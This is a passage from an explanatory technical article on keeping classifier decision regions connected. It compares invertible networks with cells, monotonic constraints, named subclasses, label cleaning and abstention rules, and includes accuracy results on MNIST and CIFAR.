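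The second construction does guarantee connected regions. An invertible network first maps the input space continuously onto a hidden space of the same dimension, so every hidden point corresponds to exactly one input. The classifier then learns several centres in the hidden space and divides that space into cells, each containing the points closest to one centre. These cells are convex and the network's inverse is continuous, so each cell corresponds to a connected region of inputs.

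Each cell has a class label, and several cells can have the same label, so a class region has at most as many components as it has cells, and fewer if some of its cells touch. For the laboratory values, centres at 1, 5 and 9 give the correct cut-offs at 3 and 7, with two cells for "abnormal" and one for "normal".

Developers can also edit the cells. On two-dimensional data, Sapkota and Bhattarai added two cells by hand where the classifier did badly and retrained it. They then removed a poorly placed cell and retrained the classifier again. On CIFAR-10, only 18 of the network's 100 cells contained any test images. One "horse" cell contained 986 test images, 88.7% of them horses, while another contained nine, only two of them horses. The smaller cell is an obvious candidate for removal.

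The guarantee holds only if each input gets the class of its nearest centre. During training, the network mixes the predictions of several cells, and a region defined by such a mixture may be disconnected. Choosing between separate invex functions can also split a class. Suppose "normal" has the score 2|x − 5|, "abnormal" has the score |x − 5| + 2, and each input gets the class with the lower score. Each function has a single minimum, at 5, but inputs below 3 and above 7 are both classified as "abnormal", while those between 3 and 7 are "normal".

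The table compares the accuracy of convolutional networks, using the best of three runs for each. A linear classifier on top of an invertible network gives each class at most one connected region.

| Network | Guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | none | 98.89% | 86.02% | 53.08% |
| invertible, several cells per class | every cell connected | 98.78% | 84.23% | 51.85% |
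| invertible, linear classifier | every class connected | 98.24% | 84.71% | 56.08% |

Using cells reduced accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the invertible network with a linear classifier was more accurate than the ordinary network, so connected regions don't always reduce accuracy. Sapkota and Bhattarai attribute the cells' lower accuracy mainly to difficulties in training them. But all these networks had low accuracy. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the robustness experiments reached 95.3%, and it is unknown how much the constraint would reduce accuracy at that level.

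*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that invertible networks can't merge separate components, fill holes or unlink two classes that are linked like rings in a chain. A linear classifier on top of an invertible network therefore can't separate the linked classes perfectly. Using several cells per class avoids this problem by cutting each ring into shorter pieces.

### Indirect remedies

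A monotonic constraint keeps a model's score from falling as a chosen feature rises. A lender's model with this constraint on income can't approve someone who earns €34,000 and refuse the same person at €36,000. The small approved area in the earlier loan example would then extend to higher incomes and join the main approved region.

With two classes, monotonic constraints on all features guarantee that both class regions are connected, provided each feature can take any value in a fixed range. For example, a path between two approved applicants can be made by gradually raising each feature of both to the higher of their two values. Both stay approved along the way and end at the same point. For the refused class, the same argument works with the lower values. Constraints on only some features don't guarantee connected regions, because a class may still be split along an unconstrained feature.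 A constraint on the laboratory value would remove a needed component.

Naming subclasses instead helps a simple model keep needed components. Suppose we replace "abnormal" with "low" and "high" and give "low" the score 3 − x, "normal" the score 0 and "high" the score x − 7. This linear classifier makes no errors on the laboratory values, which a linear classifier with only two classes cannot do. If we pick the subclass with the highest score and only then merge the labels, "abnormal" has at most two components. The main drawback is that someone has to label the subclasses.

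Correcting a wrong label removes the pocket around it in a nearest-neighbour classifier. In a neural network, the correction removes only the cause of the pocket, so developers must retrain the network and check whether the pocket is gone. Automatic data cleaning is risky because it may discard the only examples of a rare subtype.

A background class covers inputs that belong to none of the other classes. Nguyen and colleagues mention adding one for their rotated digits but argue that it makes sufficient width even more important. The meaningless images between the two groups of blue digits would then belong to the background, so any bridge between the groups would cause errors on those images too.

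An abstention rule can exclude pockets without changing the classifier. For example, the lender could refer an application to a person if the applicant's income differs by more than €10,000 from that of the nearest correctly approved applicant in the training data. This rule refers everyone in the small approved area, because the nearest correctly approved applicants earn over €50,000. Sapkota and Bhattarai experimented with bounded regions outside which a classifier has low confidence, but they describe the algorithm as unstable.

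### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it only encourages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| topological penalty | nothing | fewer pieces of boundary | mostly small gains on 14 small datasets |
| invertible network with cells | a maximum number of components per class | good placement of the cells | proof, and tests on small images |
| pyramidal network with leaky ReLU | one component per class over all real inputs, if the weights have full rank | short bridges, if the data favour them | proof, and a harmful bridge in the rotated digits |
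| layer wider than the input | nothing | separate components where the data need them | experiments in the plane |
| monotonic constraints on all features | connected regions for two classes | nothing further | proof |
| named subclasses | at most one component per subclass in a linear classifier | separate regions in other models | proof for linear classifiers |
| cleaner labels | no pockets around corrected labels in a nearest-neighbour rule | fewer pockets in networks | less fragmented slices with correct labels |
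| abstention based on distance | no automatic decisions far from the data | nothing about the regions themselves | follows from the rule |
| higher learning rate or smaller batches | nothing | fewer regions along lines between images | experiments by Li and colleagues |

A brief search found no method from 2025 or 2026 that directly controls the number of components in a class region, and no test of such a method on a large image classifier. The 2026 survey by Carrière and colleagues still uses the 2018 penalty as its main example of simplifying a decision boundary.

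Monotonic constraints, named subclasses, label checks and abstention rules are practical now for models with few features. Popular libraries for boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, offer monotonic constraints as a setting. In a small ReLU network, developers can also try the topological penalty and then count the components exactly to see whether it worked. For a large image classifier, it is more practical to search for separate components and abstain in any that turn out to be unreliable. Developers should repeat the component check after any remedy, because removing one pocket may create another.
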